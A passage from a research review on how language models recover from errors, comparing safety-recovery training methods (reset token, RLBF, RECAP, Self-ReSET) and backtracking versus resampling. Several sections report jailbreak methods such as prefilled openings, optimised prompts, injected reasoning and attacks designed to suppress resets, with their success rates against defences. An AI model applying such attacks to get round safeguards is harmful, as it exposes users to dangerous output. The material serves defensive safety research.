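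Suppose a model gets one step in 100 wrong and would make the same error again if it recalculated that step. If errors are planted at random steps, about 99 in 100 fall on steps the model can calculate correctly. The model can then do very well in training by recalculating each step and reporting a mistake if the results differ. This rule catches about 99 per cent of the planted errors but none of the model's own. Wu and colleagues' models did better than that on natural errors, especially Qwen on multiplication, so either they learned something more or the control copy's errors were easier for them to spot. But the rule would explain why planting the right kinds of error at random steps is not enough.

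### Errors that look right to the model that made them

The rule fails because whatever led the model to make the error also leads it to accept the error. An earlier paper in Ye and colleagues' *Physics of Language Models* series (2024) found direct evidence of this in the same school mathematics problems. When a model started on the wrong quantity, its internal state usually already marked that quantity as ready or necessary. Some of these errors were detectable before the model wrote the first step of its solution. Many of the mistakes were therefore systematic and not due to unlucky sampling.

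Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether extra information helps models notice errors. They gave each Qwen3 model, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the opening of one of its own solutions and a correct worked solution to the same problem. The models flagged only 13 to 25.5 per cent of the openings that contained a mathematical error.

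Yet when the models continued from such openings, they reached a valid answer 74.5 to 88.5 per cent of the time with the worked solution available, and 48.5 to 66 per cent without it. So a model can get past an error by solving the problem again, without identifying what went wrong. This helps it reach a final answer, but it must locate the error to backspace or undo part of its output.

In a small pilot, Qiu and Agarwal also trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on verified corrections of the models' own errors. None of the variants improved recovery from errors, and training on more corrections sometimes reduced accuracy on other problems. If a mismatch between planted and real errors were the whole problem, this training should have helped.

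Tsui found that how well models correct errors also depends on who appears to have written the text. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the gap between correcting a user's errors and correcting the model's own by 76 per cent. However, the benchmark measures this gap with planted errors, so the result shows that models can learn to act on errors they can detect, but not that they become better at detecting their own.

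### Too little training

The best reason to think that more practice would help is that Ye and colleagues' models learned the skill after tens of billions of tokens. But more examples do not always produce better corrections. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on answers that began off topic, then included an admission of the error and a proper answer. As the share of such examples rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its corrections did not become more successful.

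That test may have been too hard to show an improvement, because the experimenters caused the errors by altering the model's internal activations and kept altering them while it tried to recover. Wu and colleagues also tried to strengthen their training by doubling the weight of the admissions and corrections in the loss. This made no clear difference, but the result is limited evidence because the change gave the model no new examples.

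To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train some copies of a model on planted errors and others on an equal number of the model's own errors. They would need to use the same training method for every copy, try several amounts of training, and then test each copy on its own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues come closest to this experiment, but they changed the training method along with the source of the errors.

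## Does learned safety recovery hold against attacks it was not trained on?

Attacks are a hard test of learned recovery because they can push a model into situations that its training did not cover. The difficulty depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who writes the start of the answer gives the model a harmful opening that it did not write, much as training did. If the attacker controls only the prompt, the model has to detect harmful text that it generated itself.

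### The reset token under four attacks

Zhang and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who has a copy of the model and knows about the reset token but cannot type it or change its probability. They attacked their preference-tuned Llama and Gemma models, whose training had included no attacks.

| What the attacker controls | Model | Success without reset token | Success with reset token | Attempts in which the model reset |
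|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the answer | Llama | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| The start of the answer | Gemma | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| A long, natural-looking prompt | Llama | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| A long, natural-looking prompt | Gemma | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| An optimised prompt | Llama | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| An optimised prompt | Gemma | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| A prompt optimised to prevent resets | Llama | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
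| A prompt optimised to prevent resets | Gemma | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |

The attack designed to prevent resets did no better than the long prompts, but Zhang and colleagues still consider all the models they tested far from adequately robust.

When the attacker wrote the start of the answer, both models reset almost every time and few attacks succeeded. Long prompts defeated the two models in different ways. Gemma usually failed to reset. Llama reset in 84.5 per cent of attempts but still produced a harmful answer in 37 per cent. Even if every attempt without a reset ended in a harmful answer, those would account for only 15.5 of the 37 points, so at least a quarter of the answers Llama wrote after resetting must have been harmful. After ordinary requests, such answers were almost always safe. The difference is probably because a reset discards the answer but not the prompt, so the attacker's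 text still influences the second answer.

Zhang and colleagues note that a provider could return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. With long prompts, this would limit the attacker's success rate to 15.5 per cent for Llama. For Gemma, the rate would still be at least 36.5 per cent, because so many harmful answers involved no reset. The drawback is that every false reset would become a refusal.

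Llama sometimes answered safely without resetting, so a low reset rate does not always mean that an attack worked. Against the prompts designed to prevent resets, it did this in at least 42.5 per cent of attempts. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because the researchers tried the long and optimised prompts on only 200 requests. At that sample size, the figure of 37 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points.

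The models that were only fine-tuned resisted mainly attacker-written openings. For Llama, the reset token lowered the success rate of these attacks from 85.6 to 25.2 per cent. The rate fell only from 86.5 to 81.0 per cent for long prompts, and from 65.5 to 60.5 per cent for optimised prompts. Llama reset in at most 5 per cent of attempts under the last two attacks, and it had also rarely reset after ordinary requests. Preference tuning made the models far more robust, although it too used prepared text. Part of the improvement probably came from resetting more often in general, since the same models often discarded safe answers.

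Zhang and colleagues suspect that the long prompts worked best because they were so unlike the training prompts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the optimised prompts, which usually look like gibberish, are also unlike the training data but were less successful against the reset models.

Other safety training does not reliably protect a model when the attacker writes the opening. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a defence developed for harmful prompts against openings of 5 to 25 tokens. The defence reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent, but Llama-3-8B still failed in 83.5 to 87.5 per cent of cases. The reset version of that model failed in 2.6 per cent. Direct practice with unsafe openings therefore seems to matter, although the two tests used different requests.

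### RLBF on unfamiliar attacks

RLBF, which lets a model delete a chosen number of tokens, did well against attacks that were in neither its fine-tuning data nor its reinforcement learning. Sel and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when harmful output is imminent, making the model write incoherent text. The table shows attack success rates.

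| What the attacker controls | Test set | Instruction tuning | Circuit Breakers | BSAFE+ fine-tuning | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An optimised prompt | AdvBench | 65.6% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| An optimised prompt | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 13.4% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| The sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 12.4% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

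RLBF's 4.3 to 4.7 per cent for optimised prompts is much lower than the 16.5 per cent for Llama with the reset token, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. For RLBF, Sel and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and used 300,000 examples of corrections. The reset-token experiment started from base models and used 1,367 pairs of safety examples. The test requests only partly overlapped. The main text of the RLBF paper does not name the model attacked in these tests or the judge.

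Comparing each method with its own baseline removes some of these differences. The reset token reduced the success of optimised prompts by 74 per cent for Llama and 58 per cent for Gemma, and RLBF reduced it by 88 to 93 per cent. RLBF is therefore probably more robust, but how much more is unknown.

Most of RLBF's protection against optimised prompts was already present after fine-tuning on BSAFE+ data. If Sel and colleagues used all 330 HEx-PHI requests, the later reinforcement learning prevented only about five more harmful answers. With the reset token, by contrast, fine-tuning alone barely helped against the same kind of attack. One possible reason is that RLBF's fine-tuning used many more examples, and another is that its instruction-tuned models had already received safety training.

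Sel and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' method of suppressing undo tokens, but the attack success rates against RLBF stayed at 4.7 and 4.3 per cent. Either RLBF's undo is hard to suppress, or an attack designed for a single reset token works poorly against it. They tested the model with the undo switched off only on ordinary harmful questions, so their results do not show how many optimised prompts failed because the model deleted text.

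The gains do not seem to depend on a near-perfect critic during training. When the critic was 82 per cent accurate on a hand-made test set instead of about 98 per cent, the success rate on ordinary harmful questions rose only from 1–2 to 2–4 per cent.

### RECAP: starting from somebody else's bad reasoning

Reasoning models' difficulty in recovering from bad reasoning extends to safety. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), a study of robot planning, the models revised fewer than 37 per cent of their unsafe draft plans on average, though they left more than 91 per cent of safe drafts alone.

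Attacks work better when the attacker can write part of the model's reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters and made stronger models continue from them. A 32-billion-parameter model normally answered 72 per cent of harmful requests safely, but only 35 per cent after these openings. Conversely, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 36 to 64 per cent when it continued from the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

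Their training method, RECAP, uses flawed openings as starting points for reinforcement learning:

1. Before training, other models write the openings. For harmful requests, a model with little safety training writes reasoning that goes along with the request. For harmless requests, an overcautious version of that model writes reasoning that leads to a refusal.
2. During training, half of these requests come with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning already in place.
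3. The model continues from there, with 16 attempts per request. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that follows the opening scores badly.
4. Training adjusts only the text that the model wrote itself.

RECAP does not delete any text. In one example, the model continues an opening about building a network of hijacked computers, then writes "But wait, why would someone want to do this?" and refuses, with the opening still in its reasoning.

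Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Llama on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that sound risky, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Their baseline used the same data and reinforcement-learning method, DAPO, but without flawed openings. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| What the attacker controls | Original model | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
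| Nothing | 42.2% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| The start of the reasoning | 55.0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| All of the reasoning | not reported | 29.7% | 1.9% |
| The prompt, in the WildJailbreak collection | 75.6% | 27.1% | 11.3% |
| The prompt, in five other attacks | 70–84% | 29–48% | 12–21% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the skill generalises, because RECAP's training included no attack prompts. But the method works much better when the attacker inserts reasoning, as in training, than when the attacker controls the prompt. The reset token showed a similar difference.

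RECAP also avoided the usual loss of helpfulness. On XSTest, which uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, it scored 91.9, compared with 78.0 for DAPO and 90.4 for the original model. Its math scores matched or slightly exceeded the original model's.

It is less clear where the recovery happens. When the attacker controlled all of the reasoning, the model could not reconsider before answering, yet it still answered safely 98 per cent of the time. Some of RECAP's effect must therefore be on how the model writes its answer rather than on how it corrects its reasoning. When the attacker wrote only the start of the reasoning, the model's first reconsideration came after the first quarter of its own reasoning in 69 per cent of cases, so it was not simply reacting to the end of the inserted text. On WildJailbreak prompts with nothing inserted, the RECAP model reconsidered in 74.2 per cent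 of cases, against 43.9 per cent for the DAPO model.

The openings have to be flawed for the method to work. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model became less safe than with no openings, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. When every harmful request came with an opening, the model got less practice in starting safely by itself and did worse than when three quarters of the requests had one.

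Peng and colleagues also trained the same Llama model with the reset token. It gave unsafe answers in 32.5 per cent of cases after inserted reasoning, worse than the DAPO model. The two papers share authors, so Peng and colleagues are unlikely to have misunderstood the older method. But the reset model was trained with fine-tuning and preference tuning, while RECAP used reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about deletion itself.

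### Self-ReSET: starting from the model's own bad reasoning

*Self-ReSET*, published in May 2026, replaces the prepared openings with unsafe reasoning from the model itself. While the model reasons about training requests, a separate classifier labels each token. If it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the request with the unsafe prefix. The program keeps only the 256 most recent cases.

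Training starts from the unsafe prefixes in this store whenever it contains any, and the model continues each one 16 times. An answer to a harmful request earns a reward of 1 if it is safe, and an answer to a harmless request earns 1 only if it is safe and not a refusal. All other answers earn 0. To stop errors from piling up, the program never stores a new prefix from an attempt that began with a stored one. Like RECAP, the method trains the model to correct itself in words, without deleting earlier text.

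The researchers trained three reasoning models on 3,000 direct requests, half of them harmful. They tested the models on four collections of attack prompts, and a classifier not used in training judged the answers. The table shows each model's average over the four collections and its XSTest score. SafeChain and STAR-1 are datasets of safe reasoning for supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Attacks resisted: Qwen 7B | Attacks resisted: Llama 8B | Attacks resisted: Qwen3 8B | XSTest: Qwen 7B | XSTest: Llama 8B | XSTest: Qwen3 8B |
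|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 49.0% | 54.9% | 91.2 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| SafeChain | 58.2% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| STAR-1 | 77.4% | 82.6% | 83.9% | 73.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| DAPO | 74.9% | 86.3% | 81.6% | 95.2 | 91.2 | 98.5 |
| RECAP | 78.3% | 91.1% | 80.2% | 94.0 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 90.6% | 94.4% | 91.9% | 96.4 | 98.4 | 96.4 |

Self-ReSET, which has a model practise on its own failures, was the most robust method on all four attack collections for all three models. The hardest collection was Fortress, a set of expert-written attacks, where 12 to 23 per cent of attempts still succeeded. On plain harmful requests, Self-ReSET had no consistent advantage. On HarmBench, for example, the Qwen 7B model refused or answered safely 85.1 per cent of the time with Self-ReSET, compared with 86.1 per cent with DAPO and 92.4 per cent with STAR-1.

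The models did not get worse at mathematics. Their MATH500 scores stayed within 0.3 points of the original models' scores. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.7 points on the 2024 AIME competition, but the change on the 2025 competition ranged from −0.8 to +0.4 points, so the 2024 gains may be noise. Supervised fine-tuning did more damage, lowering Qwen3's accuracy on the 2024 competition from 60 per cent to 46 per cent with STAR-1 and to 39 per cent with SafeChain.

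In another test, the researchers made the models continue from unsafe reasoning that had been collected on WildJailbreak prompts and cut off at different lengths. The next table shows how often the final answer was safe.

| Unsafe reasoning supplied | Qwen 7B: RECAP | Qwen 7B: Self-ReSET | Llama 8B: RECAP | Llama 8B: Self-ReSET | Qwen3 8B: RECAP | Qwen3 8B: Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
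| 50 tokens | 38.9% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 82.1% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| 250 tokens | 21.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 45.3% | 84.9% |
| 750 tokens | 17.6% | 44.3% | 43.1% | 62.6% | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| All of it | 14.5% | 39.7% | 40.7% | 63.4% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Recovery became harder as the unsafe reasoning got longer, except for Qwen3 with Self-ReSET, whose recovery barely changed. The Qwen 7B model still failed in most cases after 500 tokens of unsafe reasoning.

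The scores also suggest that openings written by a weak model make an easy test. Peng and colleagues' RECAP model gave safe answers in 98.7 per cent of cases after such openings. In the *Self-ReSET* experiment, the RECAP version of the same Llama model gave safe answers in at most 72.4 per cent of cases after reasoning that a Llama model had produced under attack. The requests in that experiment were also harder, so the origin of the reasoning explains only part of the difference.

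### Are self-generated openings really better?

The case for self-generated openings is that they change as the model changes. With rewards of 0 and 1, DAPO learns from a starting point only if some of the 16 attempts succeed and others fail. If the model recovers with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

This chance is 0.81 when p is 0.9 but only 0.15 when p is 0.99, so the model learns less from a fixed opening as it gets better at recovering from it. Self-ReSET keeps adding openings on which the current model has just failed. The formula is symmetric, so the chance is also 0.15 when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns almost nothing from reasoning that has gone too far wrong, which is a good reason to cut the reasoning at the first sign of harm.

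Self-generated openings can also cause problems early in training. *EOPSA* (2026) studied a related method in which a student model learns from the corrections of a teacher, a copy of itself that starts from safe reasoning. Before the student had any safety training, its unsafe openings made the teacher's corrections less reliable. Self-ReSET scores final answers and needs no teacher, but it still depends on the model sometimes recovering.

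The comparison with RECAP does not isolate the effect of where the openings come from, because the two methods also differ in other ways. RECAP's openings are always 500 words long, while Self-ReSET cuts at the first unsafe token. Self-ReSET also uses stored prefixes before any ordinary request, whereas RECAP adds openings to half of the requests.

The RECAP baseline is also in doubt, because RECAP's code was not public when the *Self-ReSET* researchers ran their experiments, so they wrote their own version. Their version was slightly less robust than DAPO on Qwen3 8B. Peng and colleagues found that RECAP raised the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 80.7 to 90.7 per cent on Qwen3 4B. They got almost the same result when a Llama model wrote the openings, so fixed openings need not resemble the trained model's own writing to be useful. Self-generated openings probably help, since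 they led consistently across three models, but a fair test would use the same cutting rule and sampling for both self-generated and fixed openings.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

A model can give a safe final answer even if its reasoning never became safe. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) judged the reasoning and final answers of five models separately. They counted reasoning as safe if it contained no harmful content, or if in at least one sentence the model recognised the harm and therefore refused, stopped or changed course.

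When an attacker wrote the start of the reasoning, Gemma 4 8B still gave safe answers to 97.4 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests, down from 99.4 per cent, but its share of safe reasoning fell from 89.1 to 52.1 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was far steadier, with 97.8 per cent safe reasoning under the same attack. Across the five models and two test sets, the attack increased the mismatch between reasoning and answer in nine of ten comparisons.

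Zhou and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, though their measure shows only inconsistency, not an intention to deceive. They criticise RECAP for rewarding only the final answer. The same criticism applies to Self-ReSET, which stores unsafe prefixes but gives no score until the model answers. Zhou and colleagues' alternative keeps RECAP's flawed openings for half of the training data and adds a reward for reasoning that recognises harm, and it reduced the mismatch.

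*Self-ReSET* counts unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer as a successful recovery, while Zhou and colleagues count it as a failure if the reasoning never became safe. Which view is right depends on whether the user can read the reasoning. If the provider hides it, the user receives only the safe answer. If the user can see it, any dangerous instructions in it stay on the screen, even when the reasoning becomes safe halfway through.

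### Attacks that hide the harm

All four methods made unfamiliar attacks less successful, which is good evidence that learned recovery generalises to some extent. It is weaker evidence that recovery would withstand a determined attacker. The developers of each method ran nearly all the tests themselves, on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the main *Self-ReSET* experiments used existing attacks rather than attacks designed to defeat it.

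Recovery was weakest when the harm was difficult to recognise. In one *Self-ReSET* test, the attacker supplied reasoning that made a dangerous request seem less serious. After Self-ReSET training, Qwen 7B resisted 23.5 per cent of these attacks and Llama 8B resisted 37 per cent. Both rates were much higher than RECAP's 2 and 10.5 per cent, but most attacks still succeeded. Similarly, the reset token had made little difference to questions about toxic substances written in technical notation.

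The classifier that chooses Self-ReSET's practice examples may add to this weakness. The researchers checked it on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. When it flagged reasoning as unsafe, it was right 94.2 per cent of the time, but it missed 904 unsafe pieces, about 35 per cent of all the unsafe ones. The missed cases are probably the subtler ones. The 94.2 per cent figure is also flattered by the sample, about 88 per cent of which was unsafe. The reported error counts imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of the safe pieces. These false alarms do little damage, because the model just practises from acceptable reasoning, but it gets no practice in recovering from the kinds of harm the classifier misses.

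## When is going back better than sampling again?

The main alternative to an undo action is to generate several complete answers and choose one, which researchers call best-of-n or parallel sampling. It works with any model and needs no special token. Both methods need a checker, which can be a program or another model, but the checker has to judge partial answers for going back and only complete ones for best-of-n.

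### Twenty steps and a perfect checker

Suppose an answer has 20 steps, each with a 0.5 chance of being right, and one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. If a perfect checker judges every step and the model redraws the wrong ones, the model needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 in total. Without these checks, a complete answer has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of being right, so the model would need to write about a million answers on average, or 21 million steps, to get a correct one.

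If the model stopped at the first wrong step and restarted the whole answer, it would need about 2.1 million steps. Keeping the correct steps reduces this to 40.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the model gets better at single steps:

| Chance that a step is right | Steps with undo | Complete answers without undo | Steps in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 8.2 | 165 |
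| 0.99 | 20 | 1.2 | 24 |

Best-of-n can also generate its answers in parallel. If each step has a 0.9 chance of being right, 16 answers include at least one correct one 87 per cent of the time and take no longer than 20 steps. Undoing takes 22 steps on average, so it saves computation here but not time.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that if a model picks each of D tokens by a coin toss and only one answer is valid, redrawing rejected tokens takes an average of 2D calls to the model, while restarting the whole answer each time takes 2ᴰ × D.

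### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose that the step checker gives the wrong verdict with chance e, independently each time. A perfect final check still catches wrong answers, and the model then starts again. Each accepted step takes two attempts, as before, but it is right only with chance 1 − e. The expected number of attempts is therefore

40 / (1 − e)²⁰

| Checker's error rate, e | Expected step attempts |
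|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 329 |
| 0.3 | about 50,000 |
| 0.5 | about 42 million |

When the checker's error rate is 0.5, it is no better than chance, and undoing takes twice as much computation as writing complete answers.

Missed errors add more attempts than false alarms do. The total is 44 attempts if the checker rejects 10 per cent of correct steps but never accepts a wrong one, and 245 if it accepts 10 per cent of wrong steps but never rejects a correct one.

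Real checkers also tend to repeat their mistakes. If a checker always rejects the right step at some point in the output, the model gets stuck there no matter how many times it redraws the step. Best-of-n with only a final check would still succeed eventually.

### What a step checker is worth

Botta and colleagues define a perfect step checker as one that accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation would make it valid. They prove that some tasks are intractable without one. In their first example, a valid answer is a string of D bits with an even number of ones. The model picks the first D − 1 bits at random, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match a secret string. A wrong guess rules out only that string, so the number of calls grows like 2ᴰ⁻¹.

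In the second example, the task is to find a set of weights with a given total, a problem with no known efficient solution. A perfect step checker would make the task easy, but building that checker would be as hard as solving the problem. The theorems show how valuable a perfect checker would be, though for some tasks nobody could build a practical one.

In the experiments, when a trained checker gives a low score, a program removes the last few tokens, has the model rewrite them greedily, and continues. It can do this only a fixed number of times per answer.

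The first test used strings of brackets that had to balance, with prompts unlike the training data. When the researchers forced a deletion just before a known mistake, removing one token raised accuracy only from 33.1 to 36.6 per cent, but removing eight raised it to 79.0 per cent. The second figure overstates the benefit of going back, because the original prompts had at least 25 of the string's 32 tokens, so deleting eight always removed part of the unusual prompt. On 10,000 new prompts, the trained checker reduced errors from 462 to 200 with plain sampling, and from 240 to 179 when the sampler already excluded unlikely tokens.

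In the second test, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for a Python function. The score was the share of 800 requested cases that were correct and different from one another.

| Method | Score, with standard error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% ± 4.2 |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% ± 3.8 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% ± 3.8 |
| Deletion with a random checker | 66.3% ± 2.7 |
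| Deletion with the trained checker | 71.4% ± 1.1 |
| Deletion with an exact checker | 71.9% ± 2.2 |

Deleting at random did not help, so the gain depends on the checker. The trained checker did almost as well as the exact one, which suggests that the model, rather than the checker, was now limiting performance. The lead over ordinary sampling was not much larger than the error ranges, but it was clearer when the sampler kept unlikely tokens (63.9 against 50.4 per cent).

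### A random walk over partial answers

A checker that estimates how promising a partial answer is will usually be slightly wrong everywhere. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how these errors add up and how going back can cancel them.

The aim is to sample from a target distribution where each complete answer's probability is proportional to the model's own probability times a final score. If valid answers score 1 and all others score 0, this is the distribution you would get by sampling from the model and discarding invalid answers. The value of a partial answer is the average final score of the model's continuations. With exact values, a sampler that only moves forward matches the target distribution exactly.

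A forward-only sampler can drift from the target distribution when the checker's values are inexact. Suppose the model chooses among the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and only strings without c are valid. If the checker overrates every text ending in a by 10 per cent, the sampler picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. After 10,000 letters it has written about 5,238 a's, while the target distribution averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. Every string is valid, but the sampler's distribution is far from the target.

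The proposed method, VGB, treats partial answers as points on a tree and wanders over it:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. With chance one half, stay put for this round. This is a technical device that lets the walk settle down.
3. Otherwise, give each possible next step a weight equal to the model's probability for it times the checker's value for the longer text. Give deletion of the last step a weight equal to the checker's value for the current text.
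4. Choose one of these moves in proportion to the weights. An empty answer can only grow, and a complete one can only shrink.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the text if it is complete. If it isn't, run the walk again.

In an example with two-letter strings, the checker overrates only the one-letter text "a", scoring it 0.733 instead of 0.667. The walk therefore enters "a" more often than "b", but it is also more likely to turn back from "a" (probability 0.524) than from "b" (0.5). In the long run these effects cancel, and half of the complete strings it visits begin with "a", as they should.

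The cancellation is general. The weight of a move times the model's probability for the text where the move starts is the same in both directions between a text and its extension. This product equals the extension's probability times its estimated value. A walk with this symmetry visits each text in proportion to the sum of these products over its connections. A complete answer has only one connection, whose product is the model's probability for the answer times its final score, so it doesn't depend on the estimates for partial answers.

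The main guarantee assumes that the final score is exact and that every estimate for a partial answer is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For answers of H steps, the walk then needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, to come close to the target. It ends on a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the total number of rounds, including reruns, grows like H³. A small change to the walk reduces this to H². For 20 steps, H³ is 8,000 and H² is 400, both far more than the 40 attempts needed with a perfect checker but far fewer than 21 million.

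The second assumption is strict because the checker must give a hopeless partial answer exactly zero, which is its true value. The yes-or-no checker in the 20-step example breaks this rule whenever it accepts a wrong step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for estimates that are good only on average and for inexact final scores. That result takes on the order of H⁵ rounds and guarantees only that most typical answers keep a reasonable share of their probability.

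Rohatgi and colleagues' experiments differ from their theory in one important way, because VGB stops at the first complete answer. In the two-letter example, stopping there would leave 51.2 per cent of the strings starting with a, which removes only about half of the bias. On bracket strings, no setting of the rival methods was both more accurate and more varied than VGB at the same number of model calls. When a small Qwen model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter e, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the forward-only method. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these benefits require extra computation.

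Later work applies the walk to diffusion models. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) both find that errors in the intermediate estimates need not change the target, although they can slow the walk.

### How far back should a search go?

A good enough checker makes long deletions unnecessary. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study how a program that can resume from any text it has seen can reach a correct answer in the fewest steps. They prove that the best strategy keeps one text, draws a next step, and withdraws that step unless it reduces the expected number of steps still needed, never going back any further. On the Game of 24, a number puzzle, their method solved 81 per cent of problems in the better of two runs, against 74 per cent for the older Tree of Thoughts search, and used a fifth fewer tokens.

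The proof assumes exact estimates. Random noise does limited harm, since the program can repeat an estimate. But if an adversary chooses the errors, even small relative errors can defeat every efficient method. VGB can tolerate errors because it estimates a different quantity, the chance that an unchecked continuation succeeds, rather than the expected number of attempts left. With 100 coin-toss steps to go, one right step doubles that chance but lowers the expected number of attempts only from 200 to 198, a change that an error of a few per cent can hide.

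Going back further becomes useful when the checker detects problems late. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the checker's scores lag one step behind. A forward-only sampler gets no guidance, because the score does not depend on the step it is choosing. A sampler that can go back gets the score for that step one step later and can still undo the step.

Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, make a similar case against searches that permanently discard low-scoring partial answers, since one unfair score can eliminate a promising start. Their program stores every partial answer as text and can resume any of them later. It ranks only a random subset each time, because otherwise the highest-scoring texts and their extensions would keep blocking the older ones. On mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy than searches that could not return to earlier text,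 for the same number of tokens.

### Countdown and Sudoku at equal computation

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared going back with sampling again at the same number of arithmetic operations. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, and on 9×9 Sudoku with about 20 cells filled in.

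One kind of model learned from written records of a search program, including its dead ends and backtracking. It backtracked only by writing that it was going back, so all its failed attempts stayed in its context. The other kind learned only from correct solutions. At test time it wrote many answers to each puzzle, and the puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct.

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
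|---|---|---|
| Model size | 17 million parameters | 38 million parameters |
| Depth of the search | 3 operations | 50 to 60 empty cells |
| Training puzzles that the search program solved | 57% | 98% |
| Better at equal computation | Sampling again | Going back |

To test whether depth explains the difference, the researchers joined two Countdown puzzles into one. This shrank the advantage of sampling again and in some cases reversed it. Starting with ten more Sudoku cells filled in reduced the advantage of going back for the 38-million-parameter models, though the results for smaller models were unclear.

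The quality of the recorded searches also mattered. On Countdown, larger models trained on these searches did no better, because the 17-million-parameter model was already close to the search program's success rate. Models trained on solutions kept improving with size and often needed fewer than ten attempts. Leaving one step out of the recorded searches raised the number of solved puzzles from 102 to 124 out of 200, so some of the recorded text had been unnecessary.

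Keeping the dead ends also takes extra computation, since every new token attends to all the earlier ones. By the researchers' formula, one 4,096-token search with the 17-million-parameter model takes about 43 per cent more computation than sixteen 256-token answers. Actually deleting the dead ends would avoid most of the extra computation, but the model would then need another way to remember which branches had failed.

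The researchers trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train DeepSeek-R1. The model that goes back improved at every budget and solved nearly 70 per cent of puzzles at the largest, more than the search program it had learned from. The other model now solved just over 40 per cent at the first attempt, but its answers had become so alike that extra samples hardly helped. Going back was therefore better at large budgets after reinforcement learning, although it only matched what repeated sampling had achieved before that training.

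The experiment favours sampling again in one respect, because a perfect final check picks out any correct answer among the samples. When the researchers chose the most common Countdown answer instead, accuracy was about the same as with a single attempt.

### Self-backtracking

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to check their own steps on Countdown. Half of the training examples were correct solutions. The others began correctly, then included a planted mistake and ended with a backtrack token. As in SequenceMatch, the loss excluded the mistake.

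At test time the method combines deletion with sampling. A program draws N continuations and keeps those without a backtrack token as candidates. From the others it picks about √N, deletes one reasoning step from each and samples again. It returns the candidate with the highest average probability per token under the model. The table shows accuracy on targets that also occurred in training.

| Method | 1 billion | 3 billion |
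|---|---|---|
| Trained on solutions, one answer | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Best of 8, chosen by a reward model | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a reward model | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| Self-backtracking, N = 8, no deletion | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Self-backtracking, N = 32, no deletion | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| Self-backtracking, N = 8, one round of deletion | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| Self-backtracking, N = 32, one round of deletion | 73.5% | 64.1% |

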